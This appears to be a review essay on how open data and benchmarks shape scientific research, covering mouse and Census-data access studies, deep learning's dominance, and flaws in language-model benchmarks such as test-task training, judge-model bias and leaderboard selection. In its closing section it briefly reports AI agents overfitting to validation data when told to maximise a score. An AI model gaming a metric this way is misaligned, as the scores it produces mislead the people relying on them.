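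After the agreements, annual citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by about 30% compared with the others. Citations by senior scientists who hadn't cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, which could be chance. The number of keywords that no earlier study of the same mouse had used rose by 26%, but the number of familiar keywords didn't rise. If the extra studies had just repeated the old ones, familiar keywords should have become more common too.

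The increase in citations also grew over time, from 22% in the first few years to 43% later on, so the agreements don't seem to have caused just a brief rush of delayed projects. In the published version of the paper, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) report that free access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

A keyword counts as new if it is new for that mouse, even if scientists have studied the topic for decades with other mice. The study therefore shows that researchers put each newly available mouse to more varied uses, but not that biology as a whole became more varied. Some researchers may have switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse. Each switch would lower the count for knock-out mice, the comparison group, and raise it for Cre-lox mice, so the study may overstate the total gain. The Landsat comparison has a similar weakness if scientists moved from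 poorly covered places to well-covered ones.

### Locked rooms for economists

The US Census Bureau holds detailed records on firms and workers that it can't publish. Economists may analyse them only in secure data centres, after a background check and project approval. Between 1994 and 2019 the Bureau and its partners opened 31 of these centres around the country. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, compared empirical economists whose universities gained a centre with similar economists whose universities hadn't. They argue that the timing and location of the openings depended more on geographic fairness than on which universities were already improving.

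A centre on campus more than doubled economists' use of the data, and they published about 18% more papers in top-ranked journals. Policy documents also cited their work more often. Some of the gain went to economists who never used the data themselves, but only if they cited papers based on it or had colleagues who used it.

The effect on variety is harder to interpret. Economists near a centre became more likely to study topics related to the Census data, and to use government records and the statistical methods that go with them, even if they couldn't access the confidential files. This may have been a new direction for each of them, but it could also mean that more people across economics were working on the same topics in the same way. They may also have been learning better methods from each other.

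Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, say that the effect on the direction of research still needs study. They say excellent data might draw economists to the questions those data can answer and away from collecting their own. They also found that most users were established researchers at prestigious institutions. Among papers based on the data, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five journals, compared with 38% of other papers. One administrator told them that an hour's commute to a centre was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying.

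Landsat images drew many outsiders into research and Census records did not, perhaps because access differed so much. After 1995, anyone with a Landsat image could share copies, but economists still had to win approval and travel to a guarded room to use Census records. Opening data only partway may increase research output without widening the group that produces it.

### Open material and a common score

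In the satellite and mouse studies, cheaper access brought in new people, and research became more varied. The newcomers chose their own questions, and nobody ranked them by a single number. A scientist could use a satellite image to count trees, map a city or look for snails, and journals would judge each study on its own merits.

CIFAR-10 made it just as easy for newcomers to start, since they needed only a free download and a laptop. They could try unusual methods, but anyone who wanted a place on its main leaderboard had to sort the same 10,000 test pictures into the same ten classes.

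These studies suggest that opening up research material tends to widen research, while fixing a common score is more likely to narrow it. The evidence that open material widens research is fairly good, at least where access is easy and the material has many uses. The claim about common scores is largely an inference, because none of the studies compared research with and without one. The Census results also suggest that material can narrow research even without a leaderboard, if it is much better than the alternatives and suits only some questions.

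Nagaraj and Tranchero also worked on the streetlight study, in which news of a moderate success made people explore less. The two sets of results are compatible because opening data makes every project that uses it easier, including unusual ones, while news of a good result makes one project look better than the rest. Publishing a dataset with a leaderboard does both, so the net effect could be to increase or reduce exploration.

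Researchers have also used the same images for many different tasks. Souza and colleagues found 46 tasks on Papers with Code that involved CIFAR-10, including anomaly detection and image classification, and 64 that involved ImageNet. However, each new task could then acquire its own leaderboard. An organisation with 40 new datasets could separate the effect of opening data from the effect of leaderboards by opening all 40 and adding leaderboards to a random 20. If leaderboards narrow research, people should find fewer different uses for those 20 than for the rest.

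## Whether machine learning's methods narrowed, and why

Researchers can use a shared dataset to study many subjects and still apply the same method to all of them. For example, ecologists, city planners and doctors might all train neural networks on the same satellite archive. Critics think this happened across machine learning after 2012, when deep learning overtook approaches that had competed with it for decades. To check this, we need to count methods and subjects separately.

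### Five approaches, 1993 to 2018

Koch and Peterson gathered about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches, one of which was deep learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, lists several approaches that they say faded:

- boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one
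- Bayesian networks, which map how variables depend on each other and attach probabilities
- Bayesian non-parametrics, which let a model grow more complex as data arrive
- support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin

Yearly publication counts are noisy, so Koch and Peterson used a statistical model that estimates the underlying rate of publication on each approach and identifies when that rate clearly changed.

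Before 2013, the most popular approaches changed over time. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines became popular in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian non-parametrics followed in the 2000s. In 2013, the number of papers on deep learning surged, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

Koch and Peterson also interviewed 45 people, including former DARPA managers, academics and company scientists, to learn why researchers had made these choices. The interviews provide evidence about motives that paper counts can't, but many of the interviewees were explaining decisions years later, when they knew which approach had won.

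### What flat output means

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on support vector machines. Some years later it publishes 5,000 a year, still with 100 on support vector machines. Their share has fallen from 10% to 2%, but researchers haven't abandoned them. Koch and Peterson reasonably argue that constant output in a fast-growing field amounts to a loss of relevance. They also write that the other approaches "effectively faded away", which is harder to reconcile with constant output.

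The falling share may do no harm if an approach can survive with a few dozen people who know how to make it work, since 100 papers a year could be plenty for that. But a 2% share may be too small if the approach needs software, students and sympathetic reviewers to keep up with a fast-growing rival.

A flat line also doesn't show where deep learning's researchers came from. Some may have left other approaches, but others may have joined the field only because deep learning was exciting. Koch and Peterson say deep learning grew at the expense of other research, which assumes the other approaches would have grown without it.

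The result also depends on how finely one sorts the papers. Networks that recognise photographs, generate them or translate sentences all count as deep learning. If Koch and Peterson had sorted the papers by type of neural network, they might have found growing variety. They do say researchers explored new designs between 2012 and 2017, but they see almost no major design innovation from then until 2021.

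Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. The topics at both conferences grew steadily more like those at ICLR, which deep-learning researchers founded in 2013.

Bao and colleagues scored how closely each researcher's new papers each year resembled that person's earlier ones, from 0 to 100. They also ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year. Before 2013, staying close to one's earlier work made almost no difference to citations. Afterwards, a similarity score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.3 more papers a year.

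Researchers who stuck with their earlier work received slightly fewer citations but published more. We can't tell from this why newer work drew more citations. It may have been better, or a growing number of researchers working on it may have been citing one another.

### Topics up to 2020

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the variety of subjects that AI papers cover. The researchers downloaded 1.84 million articles posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. They then used software to group the words in the abstracts into topics, and kept about 560 topics.

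They used three kinds of diversity measure. The first, balance, asks how evenly research is spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

If research is split equally among four topics, H is 0.25. If one topic has 70% of the research and the other three have 10% each, H rises to 0.52, so a higher H means less diversity.

The Rao–Stirling index also takes account of how different the topics are:

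R = Σ dᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is large if they rarely appear in the same article. Suppose half of a field works on recognising faces and half on recognising cars, with a distance of 0.2 between the two topics. Counting the pair in both directions, R is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the second group worked on proving theorems instead, at a distance of 0.9 from face recognition, R would be 0.45. The third measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, uses only the distances, so a strange topic with a handful of papers counts as much as a popular one.

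Measured by balance and the Rao–Stirling index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure generally rose earlier, then levelled off. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed the topic software or drew the same number of papers from each year, although some versions showed a slight decline at the end. The "narrowing" in their title is therefore mostly a levelling off. By the first two measures, AI research covered a wider range of topics in 2020 than in 2012.

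This is consistent with Koch and Peterson's counts. Topics became more varied as deep learning took over, probably in part because researchers were applying it to new subjects. But topics associated with symbolic methods (hand-written rules and logic) became less common, and those associated with statistical methods other than deep learning declined slightly.

Klinger and colleagues also repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all published after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies put relatively more effort into advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips, while academics put more into medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics.

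The evidence that companies are narrower is weaker for individual organisations. Companies were clearly narrower in only five of 18 versions of a comparison of 188 organisations that adjusted for how much each published. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

Companies took part in a small minority of AI papers, so their own narrowness can't account for much of the overall trend. Companies could have had more effect by influencing other researchers. Papers with a company author received roughly twice as many citations as others, after adjusting for topic and year, and 60% of them also had an author from an educational institution. But Klinger and colleagues say their study is descriptive and can't show that companies changed what academics studied. They add that some diversity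 may be unhealthy, if it persists because academics lack the skills or computers to use newer methods.

### Counts up to 2025

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five major conferences. The number of papers grew from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords until 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of that year's papers. The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

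Research on other subjects continued. Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, grew from 138 papers to 1,202, which kept its share at about 6%. The number of papers on older language-processing tasks, such as picking out names in a text, stayed flat, so their share fell. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, researchers still published many papers in established areas such as optimisation. Khanbayov and Kurban call NeurIPS the clearest counterexample to the idea that language models replaced everything else.

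These counts mix methods with problems, and much of today's reinforcement learning uses neural networks, so the counts are weak evidence of whether rivals to deep learning have recovered since 2018. The 20 leading topics show no sign of a recovery, since they do not include support vector machines, boosting or any Bayesian method.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that some topics had fewer papers in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning: classical inference, the theory of fairness, offline reinforcement learning (which learns from recorded data), the training of deep networks, and learning from graphs.

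This decline is closer to abandonment than no growth would be, but at least one of the shrinking topics is part of deep learning. The result also depends on how one divides the topics. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, offline reinforcement learning and graph neural networks were still growing after 2022.

In a much larger study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025 in five disciplines, including computer science as a whole. They measured how much the vocabulary and technical terms in pairs of papers overlapped. Average similarity barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it rose almost steadily, starting well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They attribute this rise to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

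That may be right, but it doesn't show that machine learning itself narrowed. If machine learning grows from 20% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about it rises from 4% to 36%. The average pair then becomes more alike, even if machine learning is as varied as before.

Together, the counts indicate that deep learning became much more dominant over other approaches, while the range of subjects in AI research widened and then stopped widening.

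### Four explanations

The next table sets out four explanations for deep learning's dominance, and what we would expect to find if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks rewarded the approach that scales | Deep learning spreads fastest where publication depends on record scores, and more slowly where reviewers weigh other merits |
| Graphics chips favoured it | Its rise follows the arrival of suitable chips, with or without a leaderboard |
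| Companies paid for it | Company laboratories move first and their academic partners follow |
| It was simply better | It wins on fresh data, and other methods survive wherever they work better |

Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple calculations, which graphics chips can do in parallel. According to Koch and Peterson, Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford first showed in 2007 that these chips could greatly speed up training. But publication on deep learning didn't surge until 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest. The chips were probably necessary, but they don't by themselves explain why the surge came in 2013. The contest is a somewhat better candidate for the trigger, although researchers also needed time to learn to use the chips and to collect enough data.

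Klinger and colleagues describe a broader version of the hardware explanation, Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". On this view, an idea succeeds partly because the available machines happen to suit it. Success then attracts money for more machines of the same kind, which makes it harder for other ideas to catch up.

Most company money arrived too late to explain deep learning's initial victory. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, but Facebook didn't start its own lab until 2013, and Google didn't buy DeepMind until 2014. Money better explains why no rival approach has recovered. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent just over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, told them there had been an "insane appetite to just scale more", even as returns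 diminished. He expected the field to explore new directions once the current one stopped yielding progress.

Deep learning's advantage in accuracy was real, at least for photographs. On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, AlexNet kept 20 points of its 21-point lead over Fisher vectors, an older method. If AlexNet had won by exploiting quirks of the original pictures, most of that lead should have disappeared.

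Methods other than deep learning have also survived where they work better. Methods built from decision trees have won many Kaggle contests on tabular data, even though Kaggle has leaderboards and contestants can use graphics chips. This counts against the simplest version of the benchmark explanation, since leaderboards evidently don't push contestants towards deep learning when another method is more accurate.

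Critics can reply that benchmarks defined "better" as more accurate. A method that could explain its answers or learn from a few hundred examples might have been better for many users, but it would have scored lower. None of the counts tests this. Researchers could test it by comparing when each branch of AI adopted a dominant leaderboard with when its methods narrowed. If methods narrowed soon after each adoption, whatever the state of chips and funding, benchmarks would look like an important cause. If every branch narrowed at about the same time, regardless of when it adopted a leaderboard, chips or funding would be a more likely cause.

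The four causes may also be impossible to separate completely. The ImageNet result persuaded companies to buy chips, and those chips made neural networks more accurate, which led to more record scores. Koch and Peterson attribute the narrowing only partly to benchmarking.

Lotfi and colleagues go further and say that benchmark culture caused the narrowing. They cite Klinger and colleagues, who didn't measure benchmark use. They also cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who analysed 41 million research papers and found that AI tools raise individual scientists' output but narrow the range of themes scientists study collectively. That study concerns scientists' use of AI tools, so it isn't evidence about what benchmarks did to machine learning.

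### Neural networks and support vector machines

Lotfi and colleagues use the decline of neural networks in the late 1990s as an example of benchmarks misleading a field. They say support vector machines appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so researchers sensibly moved to them and set aside neural networks, which later proved the better idea.

The MNIST results of the late 1990s don't quite fit this account. A combination of neural networks misread about ten fewer of the 10,000 test digits than a support vector machine did, which gave researchers no reason to abandon neural networks but little reason to keep using them.

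Researchers had other reasons to switch from neural networks to support vector machines. Neural networks took a long time to train on ordinary processors, and training could settle on a poor solution, so a good result required several attempts and a lot of tuning. Support vector machines had mathematical guarantees, which many researchers valued for their own sake.

In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won a NeurIPS award for a ten-year-old paper. In their speech they recalled the "rigor police" who had kept them honest when they wrote it, and compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied angrily that sticking to methods because they have a theory, when others work better, is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you lost them somewhere else.

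If LeCun was right, a preference for elegant theory had also been narrowing the field. Critics of benchmarks want researchers to value more than accuracy, but in this case that preference probably helped to keep an idea out of favour.

AlexNet then won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor, according to Koch and Peterson. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's similar network of 1989. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that there was a lot of stigma around deep learning, and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to change people's minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have taken many more years or might still not have happened.

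"Even now" seems too strong. Koch and Peterson mention similar trends at the time on other image datasets and in language research, so somebody would probably have made the case another way. ImageNet also supplied more than a million labelled pictures, and AlexNet could not have won without a large training set. ImageNet therefore deserves part of the credit as training data, whatever the ranking contributed.

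Benchmarks may have both delayed neural networks and vindicated them, but there is better evidence that they vindicated them. More interest in neural networks might not have achieved much before graphics chips and large datasets became available, though a larger community might have thought of using graphics chips sooner.

### Neural machine translation

Statistical translation programs learn from existing translations how often a phrase in one language corresponds to a phrase in another, and assemble the most likely sentence. Forcada and Ñeco published an early neural network design for translation in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014, when new neural designs began to compete with them.

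Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually validated neural translation, but they object to how long this took. In the meantime, statistical systems had the advantage of years of tuning and supporting software.

A 17-year gap doesn't show how much of the delay was due to benchmarks, because computers were far slower in 1997 and there was less translated text to learn from. Researchers could test how much these limits mattered by training the neural designs of 2014 with only the text and computing power available in 2005. If those designs matched the statistical systems of 2005, the field could have had neural translation much earlier with more effort. If they did badly, the delay was mostly due to slow computers and too little data.

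So benchmarks clearly vindicated neural translation, and although they may have delayed it, they didn't lock the field into the older method for good. Neural translation didn't stay at the centre of language research for long either. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, papers on it peaked at 64 in 2019, and by 2025 there were 447 papers on large language models. Critics could reply that both changes led towards larger neural networks, so the field replaced its favourite systems without becoming more varied.

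### Generative adversarial networks

By contrast, "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) did not need a winning score to get into NeurIPS. It presented its generated images only as a sign of the framework's potential.

Benchmarks therefore did not delay this idea, though they did not show its value at first either. The paper also shows that in 2014, two years after AlexNet's victory, major venues did not always require a record score.

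It's weaker evidence that the field welcomed alternatives to deep learning. The new method used two neural networks, and one of the paper's authors was Yoshua Bengio, already a leading figure in deep learning. A similarly tentative paper on Bayesian methods, by unknown authors, might have had a harder time getting accepted. Someone could test this by taking the NeurIPS submissions from those years that claimed no record and comparing acceptance rates for neural networks and other approaches. If reviewers excused a missing record only for neural networks, that would suggest they were protecting variety within deep learning while neglecting its rivals.

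## Whether the evidence carries over to language models

Most of the evidence that benchmarks rank methods reliably comes from image recognition. Researchers there trained every model on the same pictures, ranked the models on a single task, and scored their answers against labels that people had checked. Language models differ in all three respects. Companies train them on text from across the web, and outsiders can't tell what it included. Users can ask them to do almost anything, so benchmark designers average scores over many tasks. Few people can mark the answers to the hardest tasks, so designers often use other models to do it. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt warns that the field may not be as lucky with benchmarks for language models.

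### Practising for the test

Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Checking for similar meanings is useful because software that only matches text can miss a paraphrased test question, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out.

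A model can also gain an advantage by training on questions similar to those in the test, even if it never trained on the test questions themselves. Hardt compares the resulting problem to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for an exam and a stronger one who didn't.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much training on test-like material affects benchmark scores. They compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and the rest later, when developers had begun to describe using such material. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

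The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both tests, which could be chance. Models that had been trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the extra training hadn't just pushed every model to the maximum score.

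The original gap seems to come from newer models being better at multiple-choice tests, not from memorised test questions or much greater knowledge. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model is usually scored on which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the prompt doesn't list the options. Newer models had no clear lead under this method. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. When the researchers removed the options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there shrank to less than a point.

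This weakens the claim that rising scores measure progress. With the extra training, the best score for a given amount of computing rose only about a sixth as much since November 2023 as it did without it. But the adjustment doesn't remove the improvement that came from companies using more computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that some newer, smaller models match older ones many times their size and are much cheaper to run.

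Equal practice also makes benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first training each model for the benchmark. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time after training, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

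When every model gets the same preparation, rankings seem to transfer again, at least partly, as they did in the ImageNet years. But none of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and outsiders often can't retrain the strongest private models. The method also measures how good a model could become after further training, while someone choosing a chatbot wants to know how good it is now.

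*Leaderboard Incentives* analyses the same remedy as a game in which each developer can spend money to improve its score on one benchmark. It proves that ordinary benchmarks have no stable outcome, because at least one developer can always do better by changing how much it spends. If the organiser tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

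### How a weak entrant can change the winner

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark with many tasks to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks, including the widely used HELM, rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

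Suppose a benchmark compares models A and B on five tasks, and A does better on three of them, so A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Then someone adds a third model, C, which comes last on the three tasks where A beats B. On the other two tasks, B comes first, C second and A last.

| Model | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | – | 20% |

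B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C never beats B. C is a weak model that happens to do well where A does badly. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any method of combining the tasks' rankings will sometimes have this problem, unless it always follows the same single task's ranking or sometimes fails to rank a model above one that it beats on every task.

Averaging the scores instead prevents new entrants from changing the order, but it gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely. If A beats B by two points on each of four tasks and B beats A by ten on the fifth, B has the higher average. If the organisers then replaced half of the fifth task's labels with random ones, B would win that task by only about five points, and A would have the higher average.

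Zhang and Hardt searched 18 real benchmarks for the changes of these kinds that would most disrupt the overall ranking. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change. However, their main test of averaged scores let them randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels, which is close to dropping the task. When they randomised no more than half of any task's labels, they could still move a model almost halfway up or down the ranking on one leaderboard for openly available models.

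An unstable ranking is bad for the kind of progress Donoho describes, because researchers can't be sure which method to build on. The same uncertainty might reduce herding, if several methods can each be called the best.

### Judges that know less than the models

A judge that makes mistakes can reverse a ranking even if it has no preference for any model. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 10. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's wrong answers. B shares only 10, so it scores 90 and ranks below A despite being more accurate.

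In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that scoring models by their agreement with a judge model reverses their ranking whenever they are right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right. They also graded ten leading models on MMLU using the answers of a model with 79% accuracy, and the ranking changed considerably from the one based on the correct answers.

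One remedy is to have people mark some of the answers and use them to correct the judge:

estimated score = judge's average mark + average of (human mark − judge's mark)

Suppose the judge marks 90% of a large set of answers as correct. On a small sample that people also grade, the judge marks 92% as correct and people mark 85%. We subtract this seven-point difference from 90% and estimate the true score at 83%.

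The correction removes the bias, but it saves less human work than one might hope. It can make each human mark worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

marks, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge marks correctly no more often than the model answers correctly. The most that a judge can then do is double the value of the human marks. With 1,000 of them, even a million marks from the judge give an estimate no more precise than 2,000 human marks would.

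The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests without being able to write either. Developers can therefore measure progress easily in mathematics and programming, but not in history or management, so they have a reason to concentrate on the first two even if they don't copy each other.

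### Who picks the yardstick

Developers of language models mostly choose which results to advertise, whereas the organisers of the ImageNet contest chose the test for all contestants. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Only a few, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), were widely used.

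A developer can pick the tests on which its model looks best, and readers can't compare that model with rivals that reported other tests. Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks developers highlight are more useful as flexible marketing material than as standard measurements.

These percentages count benchmarks, not how often developers used them, so developers could still be relying heavily on a few. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of the benchmarks it studied appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. At least eight of the releases reported MMLU or a variant of it. Developers seem to share a small core of tests and add others of their own choice.

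A common leaderboard can limit this freedom, but only if its organisers treat all developers alike. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

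Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting fresh votes after the choice would remove this false gain, but not the advantage of learning what Arena visitors like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 openly available models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test with requests similar to the Arena's rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

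Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and that they began investigating after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rivals' private ones. The Arena's operators published a rebuttal, according to LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*. The selection effect follows from basic statistics, whatever the researchers' motives. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three.

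### Many short-lived benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks often stop being useful within a couple of years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of the 60 they examined as highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be chance.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap, SE:

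S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S is near 1 when the benchmark can't separate the top five models, and they count 0.7 or above as high saturation. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the uncertainty as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the top scores on a 10,000-question test are 90% and 88%. The adjustment raises the uncertainty from 0.44 points to about 4.4, and S from almost zero to 0.82.

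When Akhtar and colleagues dropped the adjustment, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same band out of five. The count of 29 therefore depends heavily on the adjustment. The index can also be high when all the leading models are stuck at a low score, a situation that a better model could later change.

Keeping test answers private made little difference to saturation, although only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private answers. In *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues (2025) propose sealed exams with constantly renewed questions. Sealing an exam protects it from leaks, but the questions can still become too easy.

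AI models can also improve very quickly on a test designed to be hard for them. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra's score differed by about 30 points between the two setups, while the two models differed by about 9 points on the standard one.

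Rapid turnover of benchmarks could reduce herding. Nobody has spent years tuning the established methods to a new test, so an unfashionable method starts at less of a disadvantage. But a method that needs five years of work can't mature if each benchmark lasts only eight months. Lotfi and colleagues complain that when models approach the maximum score, the field builds another benchmark instead of asking whether it should judge research differently.

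New benchmarks may also measure much the same thing as old ones. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 AI systems on a large collection of benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A single underlying factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% on individual tasks. In the study of equal practice, one factor explained 86% of the variation once every model had prepared.

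This suggests that the same herd is moving faster rather than splitting up. The evidence is weak, because one factor would also dominate if some models were better at everything. A record of which methods lead on each new benchmark would help. If the leaders nearly always use the same basic design and training, then adding benchmarks hasn't made the methods more varied.

### Whether the gains are narrow

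If developers only learned to pass particular tests, their models should do much worse on ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures performance on such work fairly directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that somebody had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

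Practice with multiple-choice questions can't easily explain a gain this large over 13 months. The agent still failed to match the professional on more than half of the projects, so high scores on other benchmarks don't mean it can replace a freelancer.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models for simple mistakes, using 544 questions that people find easy. They based these on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time would pass three independent tries only 91% of the time. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which suggests a specific weakness as well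 as occasional slips.

The freelance results suggest that the gains extend beyond exam-style tests. The field could still be herding, because one approach can improve at a wide range of work while researchers leave better alternatives unexplored.

### When AI systems do the research

Recht described machine learning as a massively parallel search for higher scores. AI agents can now do much of that searching and run far more trials than people can. They may also inherit the field's preference for work that can be scored. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score, the agents often overfitted.

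Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, are concerned about which sciences AI systems will help. Developers use public benchmarks to improve the models that scientists work with, so the problems scientists contribute influence what the next models do well. Suppose chemists contribute 500 good problems and ecologists contribute 20. The next model would improve more at chemistry, so more chemists would use it and contribute still more problems. Even if every problem were a valid test of scientific ability, the model would speed up chemistry more than ecology.

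They therefore want reviewers to consider where a benchmark will steer research as well as whether it is valid. They want to keep benchmarks diverse by favouring those on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing benchmarks. If results on nine chemistry tests predict the result on a tenth, the tenth gives developers little reason to work on anything new.

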